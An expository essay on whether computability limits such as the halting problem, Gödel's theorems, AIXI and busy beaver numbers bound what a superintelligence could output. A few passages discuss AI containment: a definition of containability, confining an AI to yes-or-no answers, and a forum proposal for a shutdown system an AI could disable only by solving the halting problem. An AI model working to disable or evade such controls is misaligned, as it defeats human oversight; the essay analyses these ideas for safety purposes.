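# Whether Computability Limits Bound What a Superintelligence Can Output

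## What would it mean to bound a superintelligence's outputs?

Computability theory is the branch of mathematics that studies which tasks an algorithm can carry out given unlimited time and memory. The best known of its founding results, from the 1930s, show that no algorithm exists for some precisely stated tasks. A superintelligence is a hypothetical system that far exceeds the best human minds in practically every field. *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2021) takes this definition from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) sets a higher bar, requiring a system to reliably outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts working on a single problem for ten years. Such a system would presumably be software. If so, theorems about what software cannot do apply to it, and they might tell us,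 before anyone builds it, something about what it could produce.

### The argument and the reply

Set out in steps, the hope becomes an argument:

1. Intelligence is a kind of computation, so a superintelligence produces its outputs by running an algorithm.
2. Computation has proven limits.
3. Therefore a superintelligence's outputs are bounded, and we can say in advance what it can and cannot produce.

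Some people support premise 1 by arguing that brains are physical systems and physical systems are computable, so a computer can in principle do anything a brain does. *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) describes this argument in order to reject it. A shorter defence uses the observation in *Fundamental Limitation in Explaining AI* (2026) that AI systems are compositions of functions written in programming languages, and that such functions are computable. This defence covers only machines, but a superintelligence built as software would be one.

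The usual reply is that a problem can be solvable even if nobody can predict its solution until someone has worked it out. Mathematicians knew of the four-colour problem, which asks whether four colours suffice for every map, for more than a century before anyone proved the answer. Similarly, Turing wrote in 1950, in a remark Alfonseca and colleagues use as their epigraph, that machines often surprised him, largely because he had not done enough calculation to know what to expect of them. That kind of surprise involves nothing uncomputable. Mind Matters' *How Do We Know What Superintelligent AI Will Do?* (2019) makes the much stronger claim that logic shows any superintelligent system would be unpredictable.

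The reply is an objection to the step from "computation has limits" to "we can say in advance", not to either premise. Whether that step holds depends on what the limits apply to.

### Turing machines and what they compute

Turing (1936), in *On Computable Numbers, with an Application to the Entscheidungsproblem*, described an idealised computer with a finite program and an unlimited tape. The tape consists of squares, each blank or bearing one symbol, and the machine scans one square at a time. At every moment it is in one of finitely many states. The state and the scanned symbol together determine what happens next: the machine may print or erase a symbol, may shift one square left or right, and may change state. That is the whole repertoire. Turing's first example has four states and prints 0 1 0 1 0 1 without end, on alternate squares of a blank tape:

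| State | Action | Next state |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | print 0, move right | 2 |
| 2 | move right | 3 |
| 3 | print 1, move right | 4 |
| 4 | move right | 1 |

Turing then showed how to turn any such table into a whole number, which has 47 digits for the machine above. Because a program can be written as a number, one machine can take another machine's program as its input. Turing used this to design a universal machine, which computes whatever any other machine computes when given that machine's description on its tape. Every general-purpose computer works on the same principle, but with finite memory.

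A function is computable if one program gives the right value on every input after finitely many steps. Addition is computable, and so is the function that takes a number n to the n-th prime, since a program can test 2, 3, 4 and so on in turn and stop when it has counted n primes. The definition sets no upper limit on the number of steps. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Turing Machines* notes, some computable functions may never be computable in practice because they need more memory than all the atoms in the universe could supply.

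Much of the theory concerns yes-or-no questions. A "problem" is a family of such questions, such as "is n prime?" for every n, and each question in the family is an instance. The problem is decidable if one program that always halts answers every instance correctly. Primality is decidable because a program can check whether any whole number between 1 and n divides n evenly. OpenDSA's *Turing Machines* gives a simpler example, a machine that decides whether a string of letters contains an "a". The machine reads along the string, switches to a special state if it finds an "a", and prints Y or N at the end depending on its state.

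Semi-decidability is a weaker condition than decidability. A problem is semi-decidable if some program halts with "yes" on every instance whose answer is yes, though it may run forever when the answer is no. One example is whether a sequence starting from a given positive whole number ever reaches 1, if each even number is halved and each odd number is tripled and increased by one. A program can semi-decide this by applying the rule repeatedly and halting with "yes" if it reaches 1. If some starting number never reaches 1, the program will run forever without printing "no", and an observer cannot tell that run from one that will eventually halt.

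The limits on Turing machines matter here largely because of the Church–Turing thesis, which claims that a Turing machine can calculate whatever a person can calculate by following a definite procedure. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Church-Turing Thesis* words this as the claim that a Turing machine can carry out every effective computation. For example, a clerk doing long multiplication looks at two digits, recalls an entry from the times table, writes a digit, carries another and moves along one column. A Turing machine can imitate each of those steps.

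Turing argued for the general claim in much this way. A human calculator can take in only so many symbols at once (nobody can tell at a glance whether 9999999999999999 and 999999999999999 are the same number) and has only finitely many states of mind to calculate with. Anything more elaborate breaks down into simple steps. Turing admitted that all such arguments are "appeals to intuition" and cannot amount to a mathematical proof, but he had other support. The logician Alonzo Church had independently given a very different definition of calculability that picked out the same functions. Turing also showed that large classes of familiar numbers, including π and e, are computable on his definition.

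Writers often use the thesis to make a broader claim. The inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil, in *The Paradigms and Paradoxes of Intelligence, Part 2*, states it as the claim that human thought cannot solve any problem that no Turing machine can solve. That is a claim about minds, whereas Church and Turing were concerned with procedures, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy warns that some modern versions are "at best very distant relatives" of the original. Premise 1 needs something like Kurzweil's version if it is to cover every possible intelligence, including biological ones. If the superintelligence is a program in an ordinary programming language, premise 1 needs neither version, because such languages provably compute exactly what Turing machines compute.

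### Why no program decides halting

The standard example of a limit on computation is the halting problem: given any program and any input, say whether the program eventually stops on that input. It is semi-decidable, since one can run the program and wait. It is not decidable, and the proof is short. Hamkins and Nenu (2024), in *Did Turing prove the undecidability of the halting problem?*, give it in a paragraph, which comes to this:

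1. Suppose there is a program H that takes any program P and any input, always halts, and correctly prints "yes" if P halts on that input and "no" if it does not.
2. Use H to write another program, Q. Given a program P, Q first runs H to find out whether P halts when its input is P's own text. If H prints "yes", Q goes into an endless loop. If H prints "no", Q halts at once.
3. Now run Q on its own text.
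4. If H prints "yes" about this case, Q loops for ever, so H was wrong. If H prints "no", Q halts, and H was wrong again.
5. So no program can do what H was supposed to do.

Readers sometimes suspect that the proof relies on a trick when it feeds a program to itself. The teaching notes *Limits of Computing* point out that compilers, which translate other programs into machine code, routinely compile themselves. The proof also assumes nothing about how H works inside, so step 4 holds whether H is ten lines long or the most capable system ever built.

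The theorem rules out a single program that correctly determines, for every program, whether it halts. Individual cases can still be easy, since many programs obviously halt or obviously loop forever.

Textbooks credit the theorem to Turing, which is only roughly accurate. Hamkins and Nenu found that the word "halt" does not appear in his 1936 paper and that he meant his machines to run forever. He asked which machines never stop printing digits. He argued that if a machine could test for this, one could build another machine that goes through the whole numbers in order, picks out those that encode endlessly printing machines, and copies the first digit from the first such machine, the second digit from the second, and so on. Eventually this machine reaches its own number and has to copy a digit from itself that it has not printed yet. It gets stuck, which contradicts the guarantee, built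 into its construction, that it never does. Turing knew a more direct proof but didn't use it because it might leave readers feeling that "there must be something wrong". Stephen Kleene published the self-referential argument in 1952, and Martin Davis introduced the name "halting problem" in 1958. Hamkins and Nenu still think it reasonable to give Turing qualified credit, because he created the framework and proved the undecidability of a problem that is easy to convert into the halting problem.

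### Five senses of "bounded"

With a real limit in hand, the trouble moves to the conclusion of the argument. "Bounded" can mean at least five things.

Bounding a superintelligence's outputs can mean that all the functions it computes belong to a known class. A superintelligence that runs as a program computes only computable functions, so it cannot correctly determine, for every program and input, whether the program halts. *Complexity and Intelligence* makes the same point about any closed computable system. This kind of bound excludes a pattern of answers across infinitely many questions, but it does not exclude any particular finite text, because some program prints that text.

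Bounding a superintelligence's outputs can mean limiting their size. There are 2^n possible messages of n bits. Alfonseca and colleagues mention a proposal by the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy to let a confined AI answer only yes-or-no questions. One answer allows two possible messages, and twenty answers allow 1,048,576. For a page of 2,000 characters, at eight bits each, the number of possible messages is 4,817 digits long. Whoever designs the channel sets these limits. They don't depend on computability theory, and would also hold for a hypothetical machine that could decide the halting problem.

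Performance can have a ceiling, a score that no system can exceed. Genewein and colleagues describe one for general intelligence. Their measure, the Legg-Hutter score, is the average reward an agent earns across all computable tasks, with simpler tasks counting for more. The highest possible score belongs to AIXI, a mathematically defined agent that weighs every computable hypothesis about its surroundings and plans accordingly. AIXI is uncomputable, so real systems can only approach its score from below. It earns the most reward on the weighted average, but not in every environment. Narrower abilities can have ceilings too. AI Impacts' *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* argues that uncertainty at the scale of atoms makes some chaotic motion unpredictable after a surprisingly short time, for any level of intelligence.

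Bounding an output could instead mean knowing beforehand what it will be, which is the sense the reply uses. Suppose a user asks a superintelligence for the prime factors of a particular thousand-digit number. The task is solvable, since a program that tries every possible divisor will eventually find the factors, and there is only one correct answer. But unless the user made the number by multiplying primes together, perhaps nobody can write them down before a computation has produced them.

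Finally, people may want a guarantee that the output stays within a permitted set, even if they cannot predict the output itself. Engineers can establish that a lift's doors never open between floors without knowing which buttons passengers will press. Alfonseca and colleagues define a demanding version of this guarantee for superintelligence. They call a machine containable if some control strategy stops it from acting whenever there is reason to predict that acting would harm humans, and allows it to act otherwise. A strategy that blocks everything would therefore not qualify, even though it would be perfectly safe. Rice's theorem, a generalisation of the halting result, bears directly on guarantees of this kind.

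An argument can establish a bound in one of these senses but not in another, even for a machine as simple as a calculator that multiplies two twenty-digit numbers. Multiplication is a computable function, the product has at most forty digits, and no other machine can give a better answer than the correct one. If one of the factors is even, the product must be even. But hardly anyone could name the product's twentieth digit without doing the multiplication or equivalent work.

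Genewein and colleagues describe a superintelligence as neither omniscient nor omnipotent, and they list the halting problem among its limits, along with those from complexity theory and fundamental physics. They also warn that it is hard to tell from these limits whether a superintelligence could "cure" ageing or simulate a full human brain.

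## Does intelligence reduce to computable mathematics?

Premise 1 of the bounding argument was that intelligence is a kind of computation. People who say this may mean any of three things.

People who say that intelligence reduces to computable mathematics may mean that a Turing machine can calculate anything a person can calculate by following a fixed procedure. This is the Church–Turing thesis, which Turing defended in 1936 by breaking a human clerk's calculations into simple steps.

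They may mean that a computer can simulate every physical process, including those in brains. The physicist David Deutsch proposed in 1985 that a universal computing machine can perfectly simulate any finite physical system. As *Why machines will still not rule the world* explains, Deutsch showed that an ordinary Turing machine cannot do this for quantum systems in the strict sense he wanted, so he introduced a universal quantum computer that can. This does not make any new functions computable, because a Turing machine can compute whatever a quantum computer does, though perhaps far more slowly. Deutsch's principle is an unproved conjecture about physics.

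Or they may mean that thinking itself is computation. In *Will AI Succeed?*, Rapaport (2022) treats this as an open research question but expects the answer to be yes. He argues that only a mathematical proof could show that some part of cognition is uncomputable, and that no such proof is generally accepted.

A computer can simulate a hurricane without anything getting wet, so someone could accept that a computer can simulate every event in a brain and still deny that the brain's thinking is computation.

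The bounding argument does not depend on any of the three if the superintelligence is ordinary software, because software runs an algorithm whatever the nature of human thought. The nature of human thought still matters for comparing people with machines. If people could do something that no program can, software would fall short of humans in that respect, however fast it ran.

### The argument from Gödel's theorem

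The best-known attempt to show this starts from the logician Kurt Gödel's 1931 incompleteness theorems. They concern formal systems, which are sets of axioms and rules so exact that a program can check any proof. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems*, if a consistent formal system F contains a certain amount of arithmetic, then some statements in F's language can be neither proved nor disproved in F, and F cannot prove its own consistency.

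Gödel constructed a sentence of arithmetic, G, that is true exactly when F has no proof of it. If F proved G, it could also prove that this proof exists, and therefore that G is false, which would make F inconsistent. So if F is consistent, it has no proof of G, and G is true.

The philosopher J. R. Lucas turned this into an argument against mechanism in 1961, and the physicist Roger Penrose defended versions of it in books from 1989 onwards. It runs roughly as follows:

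1. Suppose a program M produces exactly the arithmetical truths that a human mathematician could ever establish.
2. M's outputs are then the theorems of some formal system F.
3. F must be consistent. An inconsistent system proves every sentence, including 0 = 1, so it would be a hopeless model of a mathematician.
4. Since F is consistent, it cannot prove its Gödel sentence G, and G is true.
5. The mathematician can follow this reasoning and so establish that G is true.
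6. M cannot produce G, which contradicts step 1. M could have been any program, so no program matches the mathematician.

Anand's *The Mechanist's Challenge* quotes a 1996 talk in which Lucas recast the argument as a pair of examinations. Lucas first asks the mechanist whether the proposed model of the mind is consistent. If the mechanist won't affirm that it is, the model fails at once. Otherwise, Lucas knows that the model's Gödel sentence is true, and the model fails because it cannot produce that sentence.

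The main reply is that people cannot establish their own consistency. Gödel's reasoning shows only that if F is consistent, then G is true, and F can prove that too. To establish G itself, the mathematician must also establish that F is consistent, and step 3 gives only a reason for wanting it to be. If step 1 is right and F captures everything she can establish, then she cannot establish F's consistency, because F cannot prove it, and step 5 fails. A mechanist's assurance that F is consistent doesn't help, since one can vouch for something without being able to prove it.

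It is also not obvious that human mathematicians are consistent. The logician Gottlob Frege believed the axioms of his system, but Bertrand Russell found a contradiction in it. According to the wiki entry *Penrose–Lucas argument*, the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky similarly argued that people can believe false ideas, so their mathematical understanding need not be consistent. *Incompleteness for stably computable formal systems* (2022) reports that Turing, too, thought giving up consistency was the obvious way around Gödel's theorem. The paper extends incompleteness to machines that may assert something and later withdraw it, so being able to correct mistakes does not by itself avoid incompleteness.

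Penrose later tried to make the argument without a separate proof of consistency. A mathematician supposes that she is the formal system F. Because she trusts her own reasoning, she believes that everything F proves is true, even after she adds the assumption "I am F" to it. She therefore concludes that the Gödel sentence of this enlarged system is true. But the enlarged system cannot prove that sentence, although it was supposed to prove everything she could conclude from the assumption. She infers, in the words that *Foundations of Artificial Intelligence Frameworks* (2025) quotes, "that I cannot be F after all". *Incompleteness for stably computable formal systems* notes that several authors, Koellner in particular, see probably unresolvable problems in the argument's logic, even granting that the mathematician's reasoning is sound.

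Gödel claimed less than Lucas and Penrose. He argued for a disjunction: either the human mind surpasses every finite machine even in pure mathematics, or there are mathematical problems that no human mind could solve. The philosopher Koellner stresses that Gödel did not argue that his theorems show the mind can't be mechanised. The disjunction follows because, if the mind is equivalent to some consistent formal system F, then F's Gödel sentence is a truth that the mind cannot establish. *The Code of Mathematics* (2018) quotes Gödel's description of such a mind as a finite machine "unable to understand completely its own functioning".

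Koellner defines mechanism as the thesis that an idealised human mind and an idealised machine can have the same mathematical outputs, given unlimited time and memory. Actual mathematicians will write down only finitely many theorems, and for any finite list there is a program that prints it, so the disjunction has no direct bearing on how real people would compare with a superintelligence. G is unprovable in F, but a machine that adds G as an axiom can prove it in one line. The new system has its own Gödel sentence, and so does each further system extended in this way.

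### Landgrebe and Smith on models nobody can build

Jobst Landgrebe, who runs an AI software company, and the philosopher Barry Smith make a quite different argument in *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* (2022). They argue that AI equal to human intelligence is impossible for mathematical reasons. Computers execute algorithms, which implement mathematical models, while human intelligence comes from a complex system, the body and brain in their surroundings. In their view, nobody can construct an adequate model of such a system, so no computer can reproduce what it does. In *Why machines do not understand* (2023), they compare the best a machine could achieve to a weather forecast, which only partly emulates the weather.

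"Complex" is a technical term here. The philosopher Jonathan Simon (2023), reviewing the book, lists seven features of complex systems, including chaos, a continuing supply of energy from outside, and parts that come, go and change their functions. Another is non-ergodicity, which roughly means that you cannot infer what will happen in one history from averages over many cases.

*Why machines will still not rule the world* borrows an example from economics. Each round of a gamble multiplies a player's wealth by either 1.5 or 0.6, with equal chances. The average of 1.5 and 0.6 is 1.05, so average wealth across all possible players grows by 5% a round. But a player who wins once and loses once has 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9 of their starting wealth. A player who starts with £100 and wins fifty of a hundred rounds ends with about 52p, while the average is more than £13,000.

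Landgrebe and Smith think this undermines machine learning. A system's test results guarantee its later performance only if later data come from the same distribution as the training data, and in a non-ergodic world they don't. They also think simulating a brain from physics wouldn't help, because one would need the initial state of roughly 10^26 interacting particles and of everything the brain interacts with.

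Replying to Landgrebe and Smith in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?*, Rapaport (2023) distinguishes an "epistemic" from a "logical" cannot. He argues that they show at most that nobody now knows how to model complex systems fully. Their conclusion that nobody ever could would need a proof like the one for the halting problem, which they do not give. Rapaport also denies that AI needs a perfect emulation. People drive, talk and plan using incomplete models of the world, and he suspects that a complete model would overwhelm any agent that tried to use it. He likens their argument to saying that nobody can reach the moon because no ladder is long enough.

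Simon also distinguishes copying a particular system from building another of the same type. Meteorologists can't predict to the minute when a given hurricane will make landfall, but they can build models that behave as hurricanes generally do. Similarly, uploading a particular person may require an exact copy, but building a machine with human-level intelligence requires only another system of the same type.

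These replies seem to answer the claim of impossibility. The machine-learning step also has a gap, since a system can lose its guarantee of good performance and still perform well. Part of the argument is testable, because Landgrebe and Smith predict that machines will fail constantly renewed tests whose contents are absent from their training material. They accept that the flaws they find in current benchmarks do not prove their thesis. They also say that they do not regard a complex system's dynamics as uncomputable once known. If they are right, machines are limited by a shortage of obtainable models, not by the theorems about Turing machines.

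### Wiedermann and the arithmetical hierarchy

In 2012, the computer scientist Jiří Wiedermann tried to derive a limit on superintelligence from computability theory. He argued that human-level intelligence has at most the power of a class called Σ2, and that machines will not exceed it in any useful way.

Σ2 is a level in the arithmetical hierarchy, which sorts problems by how many alternations of "there is" and "for every" it takes to state them. The rest of each statement must be something a program can always check.

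| Level | Form of the question | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Decidable | A program can always check the answer | Does this program halt within 1,000 steps? |
| Σ1 | Is there an x such that ...? | Does this program ever halt? |
| Σ2 | Is there an x such that, for every y, ...? | Does this program halt on only finitely many inputs? |

In the last example, x is a cut-off, and y stands for an input beyond the cut-off together with a number of steps. A computer can check whether the given program is still running on that input after that many steps. Even a device that answered every halting question correctly could only semi-decide the problems in Σ2. It could try one cut-off after another and stop if it found one that worked.

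Wiedermann models a thinking system as an endless sequence of finite machines, each inheriting some states from the one before. The sequence represents learning and evolution, and it need not be computable. This model is equivalent to a Turing machine that receives "advice", an extra string that depends only on how many symbols the machine has read so far. The advice may be uncomputable, and with suitable advice the machine can decide the halting problem. For example, the advice could name, for each length n, the program of that length that runs longest before halting. The machine can run that program, count the steps, and conclude that any other program of length n still running after that many steps will never halt.

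For the upper limit, Wiedermann uses another model, a Turing machine that never halts and whose states are coloured red or green. It recognises an input if it stays green forever after finitely many colour changes. To apply this to the halting problem, one colours the halting state green and all the others red, then runs the program. Such machines recognise exactly the problems in Σ2. Wiedermann considers the colour changes a reasonable model of a mind wavering between accepting and rejecting an answer, and he proposes the Σ2 limit as a thesis rather than a theorem. He concludes that artificial minds could be faster and more reliable than ours but could not solve qualitatively different problems, because even exponential growth in computing power would never catch up with the longest running times of halting programs.

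That conclusion doesn't follow from the model with advice. Wiedermann shows that the model's power keeps growing with larger advice, so the model sets no limit at Σ2. That power also comes entirely from the uncomputable information the model assumes, and he concedes that nobody knows a realistic way to obtain it. Any ordinary computer could run a red-green machine, but a user who sees red can't tell whether it will turn green later, and so would still not know whether a program halts.

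Even if the Σ2 limit is correct, human minds may fall well short of it. All computable problems lie below Σ2, so the limit is compatible with human minds being ordinary Turing machines. Wiedermann also rules out only a superintelligence that solves problems humans could not solve even in principle. By Bostrom's definition, a superintelligence only has to perform far better than the best human minds, which it might do by being faster and more reliable.

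Hypercomputation refers to models that compute more than Turing machines can. *Hypercomputation* (2012) places trial-and-error machines, which may revise their answers, above Turing machines in the same hierarchy. Yampolskiy (2019), in *Unexplainability and Incomprehensibility of Artificial Intelligence*, cites such models to argue that Turing machines are not the upper limit of what is theoretically computable. That is right in theory, but it would loosen the bounds on an actual superintelligence only if someone built a device that delivers the extra answers in a form people can use. One speculative proposal would use a black hole's distortion of time to let an observer receive the result of an endless computation after a finite wait.

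### AIXI, an ideal that no program can reach

AIXI, the agent with the highest possible Legg-Hutter score, is uncomputable by definition. The computer scientist Marcus Hutter introduced it in 2000. At each moment it chooses an action as follows:

1. Consider every program that would have produced all the observations and rewards so far, given the actions taken so far. Each is a hypothesis about the surroundings.
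2. Give each program a weight that halves with every extra bit of length. A program ten bits longer than another counts 1,024 times less.
3. For every possible course of action up to some horizon, including how to respond to whatever happens, add up the rewards that each program predicts, multiplied by its weight.
4. Take the first action of the course with the highest total. Observe what happens, discard the programs that predicted something else, and start again.

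If a light has flashed on and off twenty times, for example, a short program predicts that it will keep flashing. A program that predicts twenty flashes and then darkness must store the number twenty, so it is longer and gets less weight.

The obstacle to running AIXI is that it uses every program, including some that never produce their next output, and no general method can tell which ones those are. A computer can improve its estimates of the weights by running more programs for longer, but it has no general way to calculate the remaining error.

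Computable versions of AIXI restrict the search. Hutter's AIXItl considers only programs up to length l and gives each at most time t per decision. It does at least as well as any program within those limits that has a short enough proof that it never overestimates its expected reward. Its computing time grows in proportion to t × 2^l. For l = 300 bits, about as much as 38 characters of text, 2^l is around 10^90. Joel Veness and colleagues later built a practical approximation that uses only a narrow family of predictive models and samples possible futures instead of examining all of them. Their agent learned to play noughts and crosses and a simplified Pac-Man from observations and rewards alone.

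The claim that AIXI is the best possible agent has a weakness that is central to Bennett's *Computational Dualism and Objective Superintelligence* (2023). The length of a program depends on the universal machine that runs it. This hardly matters for passive prediction, because changing the machine changes the number of errors by at most a constant, but an agent that acts can do much worse. Jan Leike and Hutter showed that some universal machines give most of the weight to the hypothesis that any departure from a fixed routine brings zero reward forever. An AIXI agent built on one of these machines keeps to the routine and never discovers that the hypothesis is false. AIXI gets the top Legg-Hutter score only when the score uses the same universal machine as the agent. Bennett infers that claims about the intelligence of software are subjective if they ignore what interprets and runs it.

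So intelligence, if AIXI is a fair idealisation of it, need not be computable. Only the agents that people can actually program must be.

### Random sources and outside inputs

Many programs use random numbers. Usually another program generates these from a starting value, so the whole system is still an ordinary Turing machine. But engineers could connect a computer to a physical source, such as radioactive decay, that may be truly random.

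A random source doesn't let a machine compute any new function, as Karel de Leeuw, Claude Shannon and colleagues proved in 1956. Suppose a program with a random source answers each question correctly at least two times in three. An ordinary program can find the same answers without randomness. It simulates the original on every sequence of coin flips, for longer and longer sequences, and adds up the probability of each answer. Once one answer's total passes one half, it must be the right answer.

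Yet if the machine prints its coin flips forever, the infinite sequence will almost certainly be uncomputable. The chance of matching any particular sequence for n flips is 1 in 2^n, which shrinks to zero as n grows. Programs can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on, so the computable sequences can be too, and the total probability of printing any of them is a sum of zeros, which is zero. This output does not help solve the halting problem, because nobody chose the sequence and nobody can tell which questions it answers. An ordinary program could also print any finite stretch of it.

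Interaction with the outside world raises a similar issue. The standard Turing machine gets its whole input at the start, whereas a trading program or a chatbot receives new input while it runs and remembers what came before. The computer scientist Peter Wegner argued in 1997 that interaction is more powerful than algorithms. *Beyond Turing Machines* (2009) likewise concludes that a system that proves a certain theorem and interacts with its environment can in principle do more than any machine specified completely in advance.

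An interactive program's extra power comes from its input. A trivial program that repeats whatever someone types will print an uncomputable sequence if someone keeps typing one. At any moment, everything an interactive program has printed is computable from its code, the inputs it has received and any random bits it has drawn. Computability theory limits how the machine turns inputs into outputs, but does not limit which inputs it receives.

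This makes it harder to predict what a superintelligence would produce. Someone with the complete code of a trading program still cannot work out what it will order next Thursday without next Thursday's prices. If Deutsch's principle is true, a large enough computer could in theory simulate the market along with the program. But it would need the market's present state, including the brains of the other traders, and Landgrebe and Smith's point about unobtainable initial conditions is strong here.

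## What does computability rule out for every machine?

Computability theory shows that no machine can correctly answer every question in certain infinite families, but it doesn't rule out any single finite output. Legg (2006) calls finite strings "trivially computable" in *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?* because, for any finite text, some program prints it.

For any single yes-or-no question, there is a machine that prints the right answer. Suppose nobody knows whether a certain program halts. One machine prints "it halts" and another prints "it runs forever". One of the two is right, though we may not know which.

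For any finite list of yes-or-no questions, however long, some program prints the correct answers. For example, there are about 2.5 × 10^30 programs of up to 100 bits, so a complete record of which ones halt is a finite table, and some program prints it. That program can be short. It can contain the number h of programs in the table that halt, which takes at most 101 bits to write down, and run all the programs side by side, a step at a time, until h of them have halted. The rest will run forever. No general method can find h for every maximum program length, because a program that did so could produce every table and so decide the halting problem, which no program can do.

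For any given machine, there is some halting question that it gets wrong or never answers, as the program Q showed for the supposed halting tester H. Some other machine answers that question correctly but fails on a different one.

*Implication of Uncomputable Problems* (Nathan1123, 2025) asked whether people could build a shutdown system that an AI could disable only by solving the halting problem. But such a system can test only finitely many cases and needs some way to check the answers. An AI could answer those cases correctly, perhaps by luck, without having a method that works for every case. A commenter, Viliam, replied that anyone who could build such a system could probably build one that nothing can disable.

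### Busy beaver numbers

In 1962 the mathematician Tibor Radó introduced the busy beaver game to provide very simple examples of functions that no program computes. The game uses Turing machines with only two symbols, 1 and 0, where 0 is a blank square. The aim is to find the machine with n states that runs longest from a blank tape before halting. The busy beaver number BB(n) is the number of steps that machine takes, including the halting step.

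A machine with one state can halt on its first step. If it doesn't, it moves to another blank square in the same state, does the same thing again, and never stops. So BB(1) = 1. With two states, the following machine halts after six steps, and no other two-state machine halts later:

| State | If the square is blank | If the square holds a 1 |
|---|---|---|
| A | print 1, move right, go to B | move left, go to B |
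| B | print 1, move left, go to A | halt |

The machine starts in state A and prints a 1, then another to the right of it. It moves back over the first 1 and prints two more to the left. Then it turns around, reads a 1 while in state B, and halts.

The known values are 1, 6, 21, 107 and 47,176,870. No computable function is an upper bound on the whole sequence, for the following reason:

1. Suppose a program computes a function f, and f(n) is at least BB(n) for every n.
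2. To test whether an n-state machine halts on a blank tape, calculate f(n) and run the machine for that many steps.
3. If it is still running, it has outlasted every halting machine of its size, so it will never halt.
4. The test also covers programs with inputs, because one can build a machine that first writes the input on the blank tape and then runs the program. The test would therefore decide the halting problem, which is impossible. So f does not exist.

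*At the Limits of Computability* (Dos Santos, Veeriah and colleagues, 2026) notes that the busy beaver numbers eventually outgrow every computable sequence, including stacked exponentials.

### Settling the fifth number

The proof rules out any single method that works for every n. It does not rule out finding BB(n) for a particular n, and people have repeatedly done better at this than expected. In 1963 Radó thought BB(4) "entirely hopeless at present", but Allen Brady published a proof of its value in 1983. In 1989 Heiner Marxen and Jürgen Buntrock found a five-state machine that halts after 47,176,870 steps. A year later Brady predicted that nobody would ever prove it was the winner.

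*Determination of the fifth Busy Beaver value* (Blanchard, Briggs and colleagues, 2025) describes how an online collaboration proved that the value is 47,176,870. Tristan Stérin founded the project, bbchallenge, in 2022, and most of its contributors had no academic affiliation. In spring 2024, a contributor using the name mxdys released a complete proof in the proof assistant Coq, a program that checks every step of a formally written proof. Checking the proof took roughly ten hours on a standard laptop, according to the project's announcement, *BB(5) = 47,176,870*.

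There are about 16.7 trillion possible instruction tables for a five-state machine. The proof avoids most of them by starting with an empty table and running the machine. Whenever the machine reaches a missing instruction, the proof considers each possible instruction as a separate case. Machines that differ only in instructions they never use therefore count once, as do machines that differ only in the names of their states. This leaves 181,385,789 machines.

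Simulation is enough for the machines that halt. To show that a machine never halts, most of the proof's methods search for a set of situations, each consisting of a state, a head position and the contents of the tape. The set must include the starting situation but no halting situation, and no step may lead out of it. The general methods all failed on thirteen machines, which needed individual proofs. One of them, Skelet #1, behaves chaotically for more than 5.41 × 10^51 steps before settling into an infinite loop. The July 2026 issue of BusyBeaverWiki's *TMBR* (2026) reports that Marcelo Fornet used the AI system Claude that month to translate most of the proof into Lean, another proof assistant. The proofs for the last two machines, including Skelet #1, were translated within the next two weeks.

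The sixth busy beaver number, BB(6), is still unknown, and simulation will not find it. BusyBeaverWiki's *BB(6)* gives a lower bound using three towers of 10s, in which each 10 is the exponent of the one before. The first tower has eight 10s. Its value is the number of 10s in the second tower, and the second tower's value is the number of 10s in the third. BB(6) is larger than the third tower's value.

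Part of the difficulty comes from a six-state machine nicknamed Antihydra, whose behaviour reduces to a question in arithmetic. A sequence starts at 8. If the current number x is even, the next is 3x/2, and if x is odd, the next is (3x − 1)/2. This gives 8, 12, 18, 27, 40, 60, 90, 135 and so on. Antihydra halts if, at any point, the sequence so far contains more than twice as many odd numbers as even ones. Treating odd and even as random, Blanchard and colleagues put the chance of this at less than 1 in 10^224,000,000, but nobody has a proof. The statement "Antihydra never halts" is almost certainly true, and computability theory does not rule out building a machine that prints it.

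AI systems have started to contribute to this work. The September issue of BusyBeaverWiki's *TMBR* (2026) lists 797 six-state machines as unresolved at the end of that month. This followed a clear rise in solved cases, which the issue attributes largely to AI solvers. Dos Santos and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, built a system that found exact rules like Antihydra's for eleven previously unanalysed machines. The system proved the rules in Lean but did not prove whether any of the machines halts. The researchers write that the busy beaver frontier will always hold problems "beyond the reach of any given algorithm". The word "given" matters because the problems that defeat one algorithm may be easy for another.

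### Machines that standard mathematics cannot settle

Small Turing machines can encode famous problems. Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes, has been open since 1742. Blanchard and colleagues mention a 25-state machine that tests the even numbers in turn and halts if it finds an exception. Anyone who knew BB(25) could in principle settle the conjecture by running the machine for that many steps. A September 2026 preprint by Joseph Shunia presents a 120-state machine for the Riemann hypothesis, a central conjecture about the distribution of primes.

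Some machines run forever even though standard mathematics cannot prove that they do. The usual foundation for mathematics is ZFC (Zermelo–Fraenkel set theory with the axiom of choice). One can build a machine that goes through every possible proof from these axioms and halts if it finds a proof that 0 = 1. If the axioms are consistent, the machine runs forever, but ZFC cannot prove this because, by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, it cannot prove its own consistency.

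ZFC also cannot prove the value of BB(n), where n is the number of states in the proof-searching machine. Suppose it proved that BB(n) = b. ZFC can also prove, by direct calculation, that this machine is still running after b steps. ZFC could then prove that the machine never halts, and hence that ZFC is consistent.

In *A Relatively Small Turing Machine Whose Behavior Is Independent of Set Theory*, Yedidia and Aaronson (2016) constructed the first explicit machine whose behavior ZFC cannot settle, using 7,910 states. According to BusyBeaverWiki's *Logical independence*, Stefan O'Rear reduced the record to 748 states later in 2016, and Andrew Wade reduced it to 432 in August 2025. Four more records followed between 11 and 21 October 2026, some of them with help from ChatGPT. The last, by Vladimir Reshetnikov, has 215 states and a formal verification in Rocq (formerly Coq) written with Claude.

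That is the latest ZFC record on the list. In November, theHigherGeometer (2026) relayed news of a 192-state machine that halts only if New Foundations, another set theory, is inconsistent. This does not lower the ZFC record, because ZFC is stronger than New Foundations and can prove it consistent.

The first busy beaver number that ZFC cannot determine lies somewhere from BB(6) to BB(215). Scott Aaronson conjectures that it comes no later than BB(20).

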